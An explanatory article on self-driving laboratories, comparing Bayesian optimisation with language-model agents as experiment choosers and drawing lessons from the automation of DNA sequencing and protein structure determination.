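# Self-driving laboratories and purpose-built lab automation: can experiments keep pace with AI without general-purpose robots?

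## What a self-driving laboratory is and why experiments may limit AI-driven research

In a self-driving laboratory (SDL), software uses earlier results to choose the next experiment, and machines carry it out. Researchers build SDLs mainly for chemistry and materials science, where a typical task is to find the mixture, temperature or reaction time that gives the best product. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) divides an SDL into three parts: automated instruments, an AI system that plans the experiments, and orchestration software that schedules the instruments, moves samples between them and collects the data.

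Interest in these laboratories has grown as other parts of research have sped up. AI systems can now propose hypotheses, plan studies, write analysis code and draft papers far faster than people can. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof as soon as it is written, but to learn how strong a new alloy is, someone or something must make a piece of it and pull it apart. The experimental bottleneck is the limit that slow, expensive physical work places on research when ideas and analysis are plentiful. In *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, Hur and Lee (2026) argue that research by AI agents has already reached this limit. Their paper is a short workshop proposal with no measurements of the delay, so the claim needs checking field by field.

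Faster machines are only one remedy. Lee and colleagues name three quantities that an SDL has to raise: its throughput (experiments per unit of time), the information in each experiment, and the efficiency with which analysis turns data into knowledge. Choosing experiments better increases the information from each one without any change to the hardware. Quicker measurements can also help. Hur and Lee suggest using a quick hardness test to predict an alloy's tensile strength, and running the slow test only where the prediction is uncertain. But even with perfect choices, some experiments are still needed, and people or machines have to do them. It is an open question whether machines built for particular laboratory tasks can do enough of them, or whether that will take robots that can do most of what a person does at a bench.

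### The design-make-test-analyse cycle

Experimental research repeats four steps: design a sample, make it, test it and analyse the result. Suppose someone wants to match the green of a paint chip with food colouring and water. They design a recipe, say four drops of yellow and two of blue, and make it by mixing the drops into water. To test the mixture, they hold the glass against the chip or use an instrument to measure how much light passes through. If they then judge the mixture too blue, they adjust the next recipe to correct it.

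Software can take over design and analysis, but making and testing require a person or a machine to do the physical work. The cycle is a closed loop when the system uses each result to choose the next experiment without a person deciding in between.

The four steps leave out much of the manual work. Someone has to buy the colouring, wash the glasses and wipe up spills. *Science acceleration and accessibility with self-driving labs* (2025) lists the equivalents in an SDL: technicians restock supplies, recalibrate instruments and repair faults, while users supply the hypotheses and oversee the learning. Preparation can take days. *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment* describes an automated search for catalysts that make hydrogen from water under light. The researchers first had to synthesise some of the ingredients, which included 72 hours of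 stirring. They then replaced the stock solutions every four days, or sooner if a bottle ran out.

### Instruments, work cells, self-driving laboratories and general-purpose robots

A single automated instrument does one step of an experiment. A liquid handler, for example, moves measured volumes of liquid between containers, but a person loads it, carries the samples away and decides what to do next. A work cell links several instruments, often with a robot arm or conveyor, so it can make and test samples unattended, but a person still writes the list of experiments.

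The closed loop turns a work cell into an SDL. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, counts automation as self-driving only when the selection and interpretation of experiments form part of a feedback loop. The amount of robotics does not matter, so a small box of pumps with an optimiser attached is an SDL even though a hall full of robots running a fixed list of experiments is not. Lee and colleagues describe compact SDLs, which put all the steps into one device, and larger ones such as Berkeley's A-Lab, in which robots carry samples between separate stations. The compact kind is easier to control but usually suits one application. Separate stations can handle more varied work but are harder to coordinate and cost more.

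Whether a laboratory is self-driving is separate from whether it needs general-purpose robots. A general-purpose robot, humanoid or not, can learn or be told to do most manual tasks that a person can do in an unmodified room. Purpose-built automation is machinery designed for a fixed set of laboratory operations. A robot arm that repeats programmed moves at fixed stations counts here as purpose-built, because somebody has to program it and arrange its surroundings for every new task. Manufacturers and researchers often use the terms more loosely, and may call a robot "general-purpose" if it can swap a pipette for a gripper.

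### How Bayesian optimisation picks the next experiment

Seven settings with ten possible values each give ten million combinations, far more than any laboratory will test. SDLs most often search such spaces with Bayesian optimisation, which models the results so far, including their uncertainty, and picks the next experiment by its expected benefit.

A researcher first specifies what the software may vary, within what limits, and what counts as a good result. The laboratory runs a few starting experiments, often random ones. The software fits a model to the results, usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar candidates give similar results. For each untested candidate, the model gives a mean m, the best estimate of the result, and a standard deviation s, the uncertainty of that estimate. The further a candidate is from those already tested, the larger s is. An acquisition function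 combines m and s into a single score. The laboratory tests the candidate with the highest score, the software refits the model with the new result, and the process repeats until the budget runs out or the result is good enough.

One common acquisition function is expected improvement (EI). It is the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far, where a result that falls short counts as zero. If the prediction follows a bell curve, the average works out as:

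EI = (m − f)Φ(z) + sφ(z), with z = (m − f)/s

Here f is the best result so far, and z is the gap between the candidate's predicted mean and f, measured in standard deviations. Φ(z) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of z, which equals the probability that the candidate's result exceeds f. φ(z) is the height of the curve at z. The first term grows with the predicted mean and the second with the uncertainty.

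For example, a chemist might want the highest yield, the share of starting material that ends up as product. If the best run so far gave 75%, then f = 0.75. One candidate has m = 0.70 and s = 0.10, so z = −0.5, Φ(z) is about 0.309, φ(z) is about 0.352, and EI is −0.05 × 0.309 + 0.10 × 0.352, or about 0.020. A second candidate has a higher predicted yield, m = 0.74, but much less uncertainty, s = 0.01. Its z is −1 and its EI is only about 0.0008. The laboratory therefore runs the first candidate, despite its lower predicted yield. The first has a 31% chance of beating the record, by about six percentage points on average when it does. The second has a 16% chance, and its average improvement when it beats the record is about half a point.

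### Language-model agents as choosers

A language model learns a great deal of chemistry from its training text, whereas a Gaussian process contains only what a researcher builds in. A language-model agent, which can also run code and operate other software over many steps, can work through a whole campaign of experiments. In *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026), an agent commissioning a nuclear magnetic resonance set-up ran 151 experiments on live hardware in 20.8 hours, about one every eight minutes.

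Early models, now long superseded, were poor at learning from experimental results. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) had agents search for genes that affect a chosen cell property. The agents did just as well when the measurements were shuffled among the genes. On one dataset, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 59 relevant genes with real feedback and 58 with shuffled feedback, so it was relying on prior knowledge and not using the results. Classical methods beat the agents on most of the datasets.

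*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a newer comparison that uses the food-colouring problem itself. A commercial robot mixed water with red, yellow and blue dyes made from grocery-store colouring in a 96-well microplate, a standard plastic plate with small wells. Each mixture had to total 250 microlitres, and an optical reader measured how strongly it absorbed light at three wavelengths. The task was to match the readings of a hidden target mixture to within the optical reader's error.

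Each method ran once on each of three targets, with 48 rounds per run. The Bayesian optimiser began with 12 random mixtures and chose the other 36 with a variant of expected improvement. The agent, built on Claude Opus 5, saw all earlier results and could write and run Python code. Its instructions used only the names x and y for the quantities, so it could not draw on knowledge of colour.

| Target | Rounds to match, Bayesian optimisation | Rounds to match, agent |
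|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 |
| 3 | no match in 48 | 11 |

The acceleration factor, the number of experiments the reference method needs divided by the number the tested method needs, is therefore 2.1 on the first target. With a single run per cell, luck could account for part of the gap. The starting designs also differed. The agent first tested an equal mixture of all four liquids and then each liquid alone, which is an efficient way to learn what each one does. It matched the first target before the Bayesian optimiser had finished its random phase. Absorbance also changes smoothly with the amount of dye, which favours a method that tries standard curves, as the agent did. That approach would help less with a reaction that has no simple formula.

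Results from other problems are mixed. Hu, Chennakesavalu and Graff (2026), in *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers*, compared Opus 5 with a Gaussian process and expected improvement on five textbook functions, each in plain form and disguised by shuffling, flipping and stretching its axes. Opus 5 came closer to the optimum on most of the ten. However, its results on the plain versions came partly from recognising the functions, and the disguise made its results worse on those with more variables. It also did somewhat worse when proposing several points at once. On one three-variable function, its remaining error rose from about a millionth with single proposals to more than a thousandth with batches of four. The Gaussian process held steady throughout. Cissé, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?*,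 also got the best results from language models alone with one experiment at a time. Batch performance matters for laboratories because much purpose-built equipment gets its throughput from running many samples side by side.

Slow experiments with few chances to correct a mistake may be even harder for agents. In *SlowLab* (2026), a benchmark built around a year of crop experiments, language models performed about as well as the grower's existing setting and much worse than a conventional optimiser designed with domain knowledge.

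Agents could combine their own strengths with those of Bayesian optimisation by calling an optimiser as a tool, but they rarely do so on their own. Qin and colleagues' agent had access to BoTorch, a standard library for Bayesian optimisation, but never chose the method. No agent run in *Expert-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Protein Design* (2026) loaded the library either. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead builds the optimiser into the system. An agent translates a scientist's goal into a campaign, a Bayesian optimiser runs the routine search, and the agent steps in when something goes wrong or the goal changes.

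One of their campaigns shows both the value and the limits of that oversight. The aim was to find a mixture of ethanol and detergent whose droplets would meet a surface at an angle of 65°. The agent's program recorded every failed experiment as 180°, a terrible score. After one impossible recipe received that score, the optimiser kept its next eight suggestions below 20% ethanol, away from the region that later gave better results. Two more experiments failed because a lamp had shifted slightly, and their false scores again counted against good recipes. A human experimentalist discovered the problem with the lamp. The agent reviewed the data, worked out that failed measurements should count as missing, and restarted the search with the 18 valid results. The closest angle it reached was 67.8°.

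In a second campaign, the same system raised the yield of a light-driven reaction from 30% to 59% in 23 experiments. A human-directed Bayesian campaign on the same equipment had reached 71% in 50 experiments, and 64% for the same spending on consumables. The agent's campaign cost 13% less overall, including the cost of running the language model.

People can also be the slow part of the loop. In Yeow and colleagues' catalyst study, as recounted by Möller and colleagues, chemists spent 34.7 person-hours reasoning over 160 experiments, while a language model needed about one hour. The chemists still found better catalysts on average, and the model made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught.

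When software chooses the next experiment, the choice takes little of the total time. In the colour testbed, each choice took 16 to 19 seconds and the physical work about four and a half minutes. Making the choice instantaneous would therefore shorten a round by only about 6%, whereas choosing well enough to need half as many rounds would halve the whole campaign. In the light-driven reaction campaign, which lasted 128 hours, the agent was active for a little over two hours and the equipment for 34. The equipment was idle for the other 94 hours, mostly overnight and during a 45-hour stop for hardware preparation.

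## DNA sequencing: one measurement automated until it cost almost nothing

Research also speeds up when a measurement becomes faster and cheaper, no matter how people choose what to measure. DNA sequencing is the best-known example. Sequencing DNA means reading the order of its four chemical units, or bases, written A, C, G and T. One copy of the human genome has about three billion bases. Sequencing machines read it in short stretches called reads, and software pieces these together. Reads contain errors and fall at random places, so a laboratory reads each position several times. The average number of reads per position is called the coverage.

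A sequencer is a single automated instrument that doesn't choose experiments, so it is not an SDL. But it is the strongest precedent for removing an experimental bottleneck with purpose-built machines.

### From gels to capillaries

In the method that Frederick Sanger published in 1977, an enzyme copies DNA in a tube that also contains a few defective bases, and a copy stops growing when the enzyme adds one of them. If the defective bases are A's, the copies end at different A's in the sequence. Three more tubes do the same for C, G and T. A technician poured a slab of gel between glass plates, loaded the four mixtures side by side and applied a voltage, which pulled the shortest copies through the gel fastest. The technician read the sequence by eye from the order of the bands on an X-ray film.

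Engineers automated the reading first. They gave each kind of defective base its own fluorescent dye, so that all four mixtures could share a lane and a laser could detect the colours as they passed. Capillary machines then replaced the slab with hair-thin tubes, which were filled and loaded automatically. The Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the first human genome, switched to capillaries partway through. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand (2026) recall in *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions* that much of the early work used slab gels, but capillaries produced the vast majority of the project's data.

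Capillaries made the project feasible, but it was still expensive. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) estimates that the draft sequence took 15 months and about $300 million worldwide. Labour-intensive finishing work until 2003 cost about $150 million more. With mapping and other preparation, the first genome cost between $500 million and $1 billion. A typical capillary machine ran 96 samples at a time, each giving a read of 500 to 600 bases. Covering the genome's three billion bases six times, the usual standard for this technology, takes about 36 million reads of 500 bases, or 375,000 machine runs.

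### Sequencing by synthesis

From about 2007, a new generation of machines did away with the gel. They detect each base as an enzyme adds it to a growing strand, hence the name sequencing by synthesis. The version that came to dominate, sold by the company Illumina, uses a flow cell, a glass slide with channels for liquid. It works as follows:

1. Before the run, a technician or a liquid handler breaks the DNA into fragments and joins short known sequences, called adapters, to their ends. The machine washes the fragments over the flow cell, where matching strands on the glass catch the adapters.
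2. An enzyme copies each fragment on the spot until it forms a cluster of identical strands, bright enough for a camera to see.
3. The machine pumps in all four bases. Each carries a dye that identifies it and a chemical cap that stops the strand from growing further, so every strand gains exactly one base.
4. The machine rinses away the leftovers, lights up the flow cell and takes an image. The colour of each cluster shows which base it has just gained.
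5. A chemical removes the dyes and caps, and the machine returns to step 3. After 150 rounds, each cluster has given a read of 150 bases.

A single cluster is read more slowly than DNA in a capillary, but one image records millions of clusters and one dose of liquid supplies them all, so the cost of each round is spread over millions of reads.

Shrinking the sequencing reaction to a dot on a glass slide eliminated the gel lane that each read had required. A robot that poured and loaded gels ten times as fast as a technician would still have needed a lane for every read. Copying DNA fragments on the slide also eliminated a task that robots had already taken over. Laboratories had previously multiplied each fragment in its own colony of bacteria, and the large genome centres had machines to pick the colonies.

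### The fall in cost

NHGRI tracked costs at the sequencing centres it funded from 2001 to 2022. These are some of its figures:

| Date | Cost per human genome | Cost per million bases | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95,263,072 | $5,292.39 | Capillaries |
| October 2007 | $7,147,571 | $397.09 | Capillaries |
| October 2008 | $342,502 | $3.81 | Sequencing by synthesis |
| January 2012 | $7,666 | $0.09 | Sequencing by synthesis |
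| April 2015 | $4,211 | $0.05 | Sequencing by synthesis |
| July 2015 | $1,363 | $0.015 | Sequencing by synthesis |
| May 2022 | $525 | $0.006 | Sequencing by synthesis |

The cost of sequencing a genome fell by a factor of about 181,000. If it had only halved every two years or so, in line with Moore's law for computer chips, a genome would still have cost $78,229 in 2022.

Wetterstrand and LoTempio (2026) explain in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* that the institute calculated the cost of a genome from the cost of a million bases and the number of bases a genome would need, and that for much of the period the centres were mostly sequencing other things. The institute assumed six-fold coverage for capillary machines and 30-fold for sequencing by synthesis, because short reads are harder to piece together. In the year after October 2007, the cost per base therefore fell 104-fold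 but the cost per genome only 21-fold. Over the whole period, the cost per base fell about 900,000-fold.

The costs include labour, chemicals, overheads and the price of instruments spread over three years. They leave out quality control, assembling reads into a genome and interpreting the result.

Refining the capillary method cut the cost 13-fold in six years. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand credit the centres with economies of scale, better sample preparation and more economical use of chemicals, but attribute most of the overall fall to new machines. The sharp drop in 2015 came with Illumina's HiSeq X Ten. Its chemistry was largely unchanged, and the gain came from running many instruments in parallel. Over the next seven years, the cost fell only 2.6-fold.

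The centres sequenced about 42 billion bases in the year to March 2003 and about 3,000 trillion in the year to February 2021, roughly 73,000 times as many. Over the same period, NHGRI's annual sequencing budget fell from $199 million to $60 million.

### The cheapest and fastest machines in 2026

In October 2026, Ultima Genomics (2026) announced an upgrade to its UG200 sequencers "enabling the $60 genome", the lowest price on offer. The University of Minnesota Genomics Center, which runs a UG200, says the $60 pays only for the sequencing chemicals, at 30-fold coverage. The machine replaces the flow cell with an open silicon wafer, which spins like a compact disc to spread the liquids and carry the clusters past two fixed cameras. One wafer yields up to 20 billion reads. According to the genomics blog omicsomics (2026), the largest model has two chemistry stations for each optical station,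 so it can photograph one wafer while another receives its next base.

Customers pay more than $60. UMGC charges researchers at its own university at least $3,204 to sequence a full wafer of 10 to 12 billion reads, or about $134 per genome if 24 genomes share the wafer, as they did in a 2025 UMGC project. Human Longevity (2026) sells clinical-grade genomes to the public for $599. Complete Genomics' *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs* lists expenses that headline prices like the $60 figure omit, including labour, sample preparation, data storage and the instrument. The $60 figure therefore cannot simply be appended to NHGRI's series, which includes labour and equipment.

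The fastest commercial platform is the AXELIOS 1, which Roche (2026) launched in June. It converts the DNA into a longer stand-in molecule, then threads this through a tiny pore that detects the bases electrically. Roche (2026) reports that it sequences about 16 genomes in a four-hour run, or 5.5 hours including set-up and cleanup. Making the stand-in molecules takes a separate instrument and about four more hours, as omicsomics (2026) notes, and a genome costs about $150. The Broad Institute's *Broad Clinical Labs sets new GUINNESS WORLD RECORDS™ title* reports that its laboratory used Roche's technology to set the record for a single genome, at under four hours including analysis. The previous record was five hours and two minutes.

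The UG200 Ultra is rated for more genomes a day than the AXELIOS 1, but each of its wafers takes longer than an AXELIOS run. Ultima Genomics (2026) rates the UG200 Ultra at more than 60,000 genomes a year, or about 164 a day, while four queued runs on the AXELIOS 1 give about 64 genomes in 22 hours.

For most users, the run is a small part of the wait. At UMGC a run lasts about 20 hours, but a customer waits four to seven working days for a priority order and up to 21 for the cheapest service. These times exclude sample preparation. A faster sequencer would save these customers little time unless the centre also shortened its queue.

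### Work outside the sequencer

Someone still has to draw the blood or cut the tissue. A technician or another machine must then break open the cells, purify the DNA and prepare the library, the collection of DNA fragments with adapters attached. UMGC's customers email a form and drop off their samples on campus or ship them.

Separate purpose-built machines do much of the preparation. CLP Magazine reports that Ultima's customers can run sample preparation and copying on liquid handlers they already own, or buy one for the purpose. People still do some of the handling, and NEB's *Germline Whole genome Sequencing with Ultima Genomics* puts the hands-on time for the copying stage at ten minutes. At the sequencer, people mostly load and restock. Ultima Genomics says its machine can queue ten wafers and run around the clock with staff present for a single shift.

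The cost of sequencing fell enormously without any machine that could do the whole job. People still carried tubes and plates between stages, but this did not prevent the fall because one trip can serve many samples. An experiment that needs a new decision and set-up for every sample would gain much less from this arrangement.

### Why sequencing suited automation

Purified DNA is chemically much the same whatever it comes from, so the centres that had sequenced people could move on to chickens, honeybees and sea urchins with the same machines. The output is equally uniform, a string written in four letters that any computer can store and compare. Protein structures also have a standard format, but each protein may need its own preparation before its structure can be determined. Biologists also learned to answer other questions by sequencing. To measure how active a gene is, for instance,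 they copy its RNA messages into DNA and count the reads.

Reading the same DNA several times helps catch errors. Reads in the Human Genome Project were about 99% accurate, and Wetterstrand and LoTempio note that six-fold coverage reduced the error rate to one base in 10,000. Engineers could therefore accept shorter reads if they were cheap enough to repeat. Repetition helps less when every read contains the same error, or when the reads are too short to place in the genome.

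Demand was also large enough to repay the cost of specialised machines, and much of it was publicly funded. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand explain that after the Human Genome Project, NHGRI paid for general sequencing capacity and took proposals from biologists for what to sequence. This kept large centres busy with projects that differed scientifically but required nearly identical work from the machines. The first human genome also lowered later costs, because laboratories could compare new reads with it instead of assembling each genome from scratch.

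Specialising in short reads made it harder to detect large rearrangements of DNA, which older, more expensive methods could sometimes find. Finding them takes long-read machines, often combined with other methods. In August 2026 the Taiwanese news outlet 台灣產經新聞網 reported, in *科學家重建首個活人完整基因組* (2026), the first complete genome of a living person, with the chromosomes from each parent reconstructed separately. Adam Phillippy, a senior author, put the current cost of such a genome at about $5,000, many times that of a short-read one.

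### What cheap sequencing accelerated and what it did not

Cheap sequencing made new kinds of study possible. In the early 2000s, the HapMap project set out to catalogue common genetic differences among more than 250 people. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand estimate that sequencing all their genomes in full might have cost over $2.5 billion, so the project sequenced selected regions instead. In 2019, a successor project paid some $3 million to have about 2,000 full genomes sequenced.

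Research on diseases caused by a single gene benefited especially. From 2010, researchers could compare the protein-coding DNA of a few patients with that of healthy relatives and identify the faulty gene. Cancer researchers compared tumours with healthy tissue from the same patients and found nearly 300 genes that drive the disease. Sequencing a tumour can now help a doctor choose a drug.

Finding a difference in DNA is much easier than learning what it does. Two unrelated people differ at roughly three million places, and nearly all of those differences don't affect any given trait. For common conditions such as type 2 diabetes, dozens or hundreds of variants may each have a slight effect, and most of them lie outside the DNA that codes for proteins. Studies have linked over 70,000 variants to human traits, but Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand stress how hard it is to tell which variants are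 responsible and which genes they act on. More sequencing can strengthen the statistics, but to establish the mechanism, someone usually has to alter the DNA in cells or animals and observe the result, and there is no single standard procedure for doing so.

Diagnosis has a similar gap. Phillippy told 台灣產經新聞網 that doctors may still find no genetic cause in more than half of the cases they investigate. He blamed the limited accuracy of current tests and hopes that complete genomes will help, so better sequencing may close part of the gap.

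AI has started to help interpret DNA sequences. *Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome Atlas maps all 9 billion possible human DNA changes* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a set of predictions covering every possible single-letter change to the human genome, three alternatives at each of about three billion positions. These predictions can help biologists choose which variants to test first, but they also produce far more candidates than laboratories can test, so experiments are again the bottleneck, now at the later stage of testing variants.

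Other delays have little to do with laboratory machines. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand expect the main obstacle for large disease studies to be combining genomes with health records, which raises technical problems and depends on what patients have consented to. A drug that starts from a genetic discovery must still go through years of clinical trials, and developing a new medicine has not become cheaper as sequencing a genome has.

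## Protein structures: automated crystallography, electron microscopy and the data behind AlphaFold

A gene's sequence gives the order of amino acids in the protein it codes for, but not the shape the chain folds into. Biologists want the shape because it largely determines what the protein can do, and chemists can use it to design drugs. The structure of an HIV enzyme, for instance, led to the first protease inhibitors for AIDS. By the late 1990s, sequencing machines were revealing new proteins far faster than anyone could work out their structures.

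In the early 1990s, Andrzej Joachimiak and six colleagues spent more than two years on the structure of a single large protein, GroEL (Science, 2008). By 2008 Joachimiak headed a centre that solved about 180 structures a year, and he estimated that a protein as difficult as GroEL would take about two months.

His centre relied mainly on X-ray crystallography. Researchers pack copies of a protein into a crystal, fire X-rays at it and calculate the positions of the atoms from the pattern of scattered rays. Crystallography involves a series of very different tasks that engineers had to automate separately, whereas a sequencer repeats one chemical reaction.

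### From gene to crystal

A laboratory first inserts the gene into a microbe, often the bacterium *E. coli*, which produces the protein. This step, called expression, often fails or gives a protein that won't dissolve. In *The JCSG high-throughput structural biology pipeline*, Elsliger, Deacon and colleagues (2010) describe how one American centre guarded against such failures. Software estimated each protein's chance of success, and the centre made several versions of the gene, including shortened ones and related genes from other species. It tested them all in tiny cultures to see which proteins were likely to crystallise.

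To purify the protein, a technician or a robot breaks open the cells and runs the contents through a column that binds a chemical tag on the protein. Robots can purify many proteins in parallel.

Researchers grow protein crystals by trial and error because nobody can reliably predict which solution will work. At the National High-Throughput Crystallization Center in Buffalo, New York, staff prepare the sample and load it by hand. A liquid handler then takes 10 to 15 minutes to fill a 1,536-well microplate, mixing 200 nanolitres of protein with a different chemical cocktail in each well. An automated microscope photographs the wells repeatedly for six weeks. *20 years of crystal hits* (Lynch, Snell and colleagues, 2023) reports that the centre has screened more than 18,000 samples. In a study of 679 of them, 196 gave crystals and 157 eventually gave structures.

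The Photon Factory, a Japanese X-ray facility, has a robot that tests about 800 crystallisation conditions in half an hour, and software that spots crystals in images with error rates below 5%. Even so, Matsugaki and Senda (2025) call crystallisation the most challenging bottleneck in the field in *Advances in macromolecular crystallography at the Photon Factory*. Robots have made each attempt quick, but some proteins do not crystallise in any condition tried.

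### From crystal to atomic model

The crystal then has to be scooped out of its drop with a tiny loop on a pin and frozen. People still normally do this, according to *CHiMP*, a paper on crystal-recognition software. Some facilities avoid this step by putting the whole plate in the X-ray beam. At the Photon Factory, however, users of this method must mark each crystal's position by hand and may need to combine data from dozens of crystals.

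Once the crystals are frozen on standard pins, machines can do most of the remaining work. The X-rays come from a synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator. Researchers once had to enter the shielded experimental room to change each crystal. Now a robot arm, called a sample changer, takes crystals from a tank of liquid nitrogen and places them in the beam. Each tank at the National Synchrotron Light Source II in New York holds 384 crystals (Aishima, Andi and colleagues, 2025, *Structural biology at the National Synchrotron Light Source II*).

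The Photon Factory's software finds the crystal by photographing the loop that holds it from eight angles and then scanning the loop with a weak X-ray beam. This works more than 90% of the time, and Matsugaki and Senda found no significant difference in quality between automatic and manual data. The system collected over 11,000 datasets in 2023, but researchers deposit only about 300 structures a year from the facility's data, which suggests that measuring crystals is no longer the bottleneck.

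The detector records the strength of each scattered ray but not its phase, the position of the wave in its cycle, and both are needed to calculate the protein's structure. Crystallographers often borrow approximate phases from a similar protein whose structure is known. If there is none, they can now use a structure predicted by AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that this has worked in cases where every known structure had failed. *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* presents a tool that automatically builds the atomic model from the protein's sequence and the X-ray data, improving the prediction as it goes.

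### Electron microscopy without crystals

Cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) can determine a protein's structure without crystallizing it. A technician places a drop of purified protein on a metal grid three millimetres wide, blots away nearly all of it with filter paper and plunges the grid into liquid ethane. The water freezes too quickly for ice crystals to form. An electron microscope photographs hundreds of thousands of protein molecules lying at different angles in the frozen film, and software combines the images into a three-dimensional map.

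Automation has made the imaging much faster, but preparing the grid is still delicate. The film should be less than 50 nanometres thick, with intact molecules spread densely and facing in many directions. Blotting removes about 99.99% of the drop (*CryoWriter*), so small variations matter. *EasyGrid* (Gemin, Armijo and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine that replaces the filter paper with a 30-millisecond blast of air and freezes the grid with jets of ethane. The machine also measures ice thickness with a laser, so researchers can reject bad grids without using expensive microscope time. Gemin and colleagues still consider sample preparation a major bottleneck for most cryo-EM projects.

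Cryo-EM is best for large proteins and complexes, many of which are hard to crystallise. In *Cryo-EM*, Subramaniam, Kühlbrandt and Henderson (2026) count about 7,200 cryo-EM structures deposited in 2025, compared with about 10,000 from crystallography.

### The cost of a structure

Much of the crystallography equipment came out of the Protein Structure Initiative (PSI), which the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS) ran from 2000 to 2015. The PSI aimed to make the structures of most proteins easy to obtain from their DNA sequences. Its centres would solve the structures of a few representative proteins from each family, and computers would model the rest.

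Michalska and Joachimiak (2021), in *Structural genomics and the Protein Data Bank*, put the programme's output at more than 9,400 structures, while Lynch and colleagues put it at 6,920. The cost per structure fell steadily. NIGMS (2007) put it at $138,000 in the fifth year and $94,000 at the large centres in the sixth, including spending on new technology. By 2008, supporters of the programme were citing $66,000, down from about $250,000 in 2000. This roughly fourfold fall took eight years, whereas the cost of sequencing a genome fell 13-fold in six years even before the new generation of machines arrived.

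One reason for the slower fall was that most proteins dropped out along the way. *Structural genomics of infectious disease drug targets* gives a full set of figures for a similar US-funded centre in Seattle, partway through its work:

| Stage reached | Proteins | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Gene cloned | 4,178 | |
| Soluble protein produced | 2,376 | 57% |
| Protein purified | 1,483 | 62% |
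| Crystals suitable for X-rays | 726 | 49% |
| X-ray structure | 226 | 31% |

No single step looks disastrous, but only about 5% of the proteins made it through all of them. The centre solved another 14 proteins by nuclear magnetic resonance, which needs no crystal. Even including those, it cloned about 17 genes for every protein solved. The PSI had a similar record. *Macro-to-Micro Structural Proteomics* cites programme statistics in which fewer than 5% of the proteins cloned and expressed gave a crystal structure. A faster robot allows more attempts, but the laboratory still has to pay for those that fail.

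### Fragment screening on a coronavirus enzyme

The same equipment is far more productive when researchers study one protein many times. In fragment screening, they soak hundreds of crystals of a protein, each in a different very small molecule, called a fragment, and look for any that bind. Fragments bind weakly, but chemists can use the structures to see where a larger molecule could bind to the protein.

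In early 2020, researchers used the XChem facility at Diamond Light Source, the UK's synchrotron, to screen the main protease of SARS-CoV-2, an enzyme the virus needs to multiply. Douangamath, Fearon and colleagues (2020) describe the campaign in *Crystallographic and electrophilic fragment screening of the SARS-CoV-2 main protease*. The team first found conditions that produced good crystals of the enzyme within 24 hours. A liquid handler added 55 nanolitres of fragment solution to each drop, and after about an hour the researchers mounted and froze the crystals. They tested 1,176 fragments this way, plus 68 reactive ones identified in an earlier screen.

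The team obtained 1,638 usable datasets from 1,877 mounted crystals, a success rate of 87%. Software processed the data without manual adjustment and flagged possible fragments. Several researchers then reviewed each model by eye and recorded how confident they were in it. This process yielded 96 structures with a bound fragment, which the team immediately released online.

The success rate was high because the team had solved the hard problems of producing and crystallising the protein before the screen began. After that, every sample needed almost the same treatment, as in sequencing. The hits were still far from being drugs. The next step is to turn a weakly binding fragment into a molecule that binds much more strongly, which requires chemists to make and test new compounds. *A New Fragment‐Based Pharmacophore Virtual Screening Workflow* identifies this step as a key bottleneck.

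### The dispute over which structures to solve

The PSI chose most of its proteins because they were unlike any already solved, and often nobody knew what they did. In December 2007 an outside review panel called this focus on novelty "seriously flawed". It found that the large centres were not cost-effective for biomedical research. Sequencing was revealing new protein families faster than the centres could solve representative structures, and the computer models of related proteins were usually too coarse to show how a protein worked. Janet Smith, who led the panel, contrasted biologists' limited interest in the PSI's work with their eager and immediate use of data from the Human Genome Project.

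The programme's defenders replied that most new families were tiny, and that most proteins belonged to a few large families, which the PSI was targeting. The PSI was contributing about 40% of the world's novel structures, and by one estimate these made more than 40,000 additional models possible. Ian Wilson, who headed one of the centres, argued that the benefits would take time to appear.

Lee, de Beer and colleagues (2011), in *1,000 structures and more from the MCSG*, could suggest a function for more than 90% of the structures from Joachimiak's centre. Most of these suggestions came from computer comparisons with other proteins, and only 2% of the solved proteins had a function backed by the most reliable kinds of evidence.

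From 2010 the PSI concentrated on proteins that biologists considered important. In 2013 NIGMS decided to close the program, on which it had spent about $70 million a year. Scientific American's *Two 'Big Science' NIH Programs Get the Ax* quoted the crystallographer Gregory Petsko, who was delighted and argued that a few hundred individual researchers would probably have solved more relevant proteins with the money.

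### How public deposits became AlphaFold's training data

The PSI's structures went into the Protein Data Bank (PDB), structural biologists' worldwide public archive. Each entry lists the protein's sequence and the positions of its atoms in a standard format. Crystallographers drew up guidelines for deposits in 1989, and funders and journals later adopted stricter ones. The PSI required its centres to release results quickly, and its staff worked with the PDB on standards and quality checks.

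The archive therefore held a large set of protein sequences paired with their measured structures, which is what a machine-learning system needs. AlphaFold's developers trained a neural network to predict the structure from the sequence, correcting it whenever its prediction differed from the deposited structure. The network also compares a protein's sequence with those of related proteins in other species, which cheap sequencing had made available. These comparisons contain clues to the protein's shape because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution.

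Experiments also provided the structures used to test AlphaFold. In CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, modellers predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. Structural genomics programmes supplied many of these targets. AlphaFold 2 won in 2020 with far more accurate models than earlier methods.

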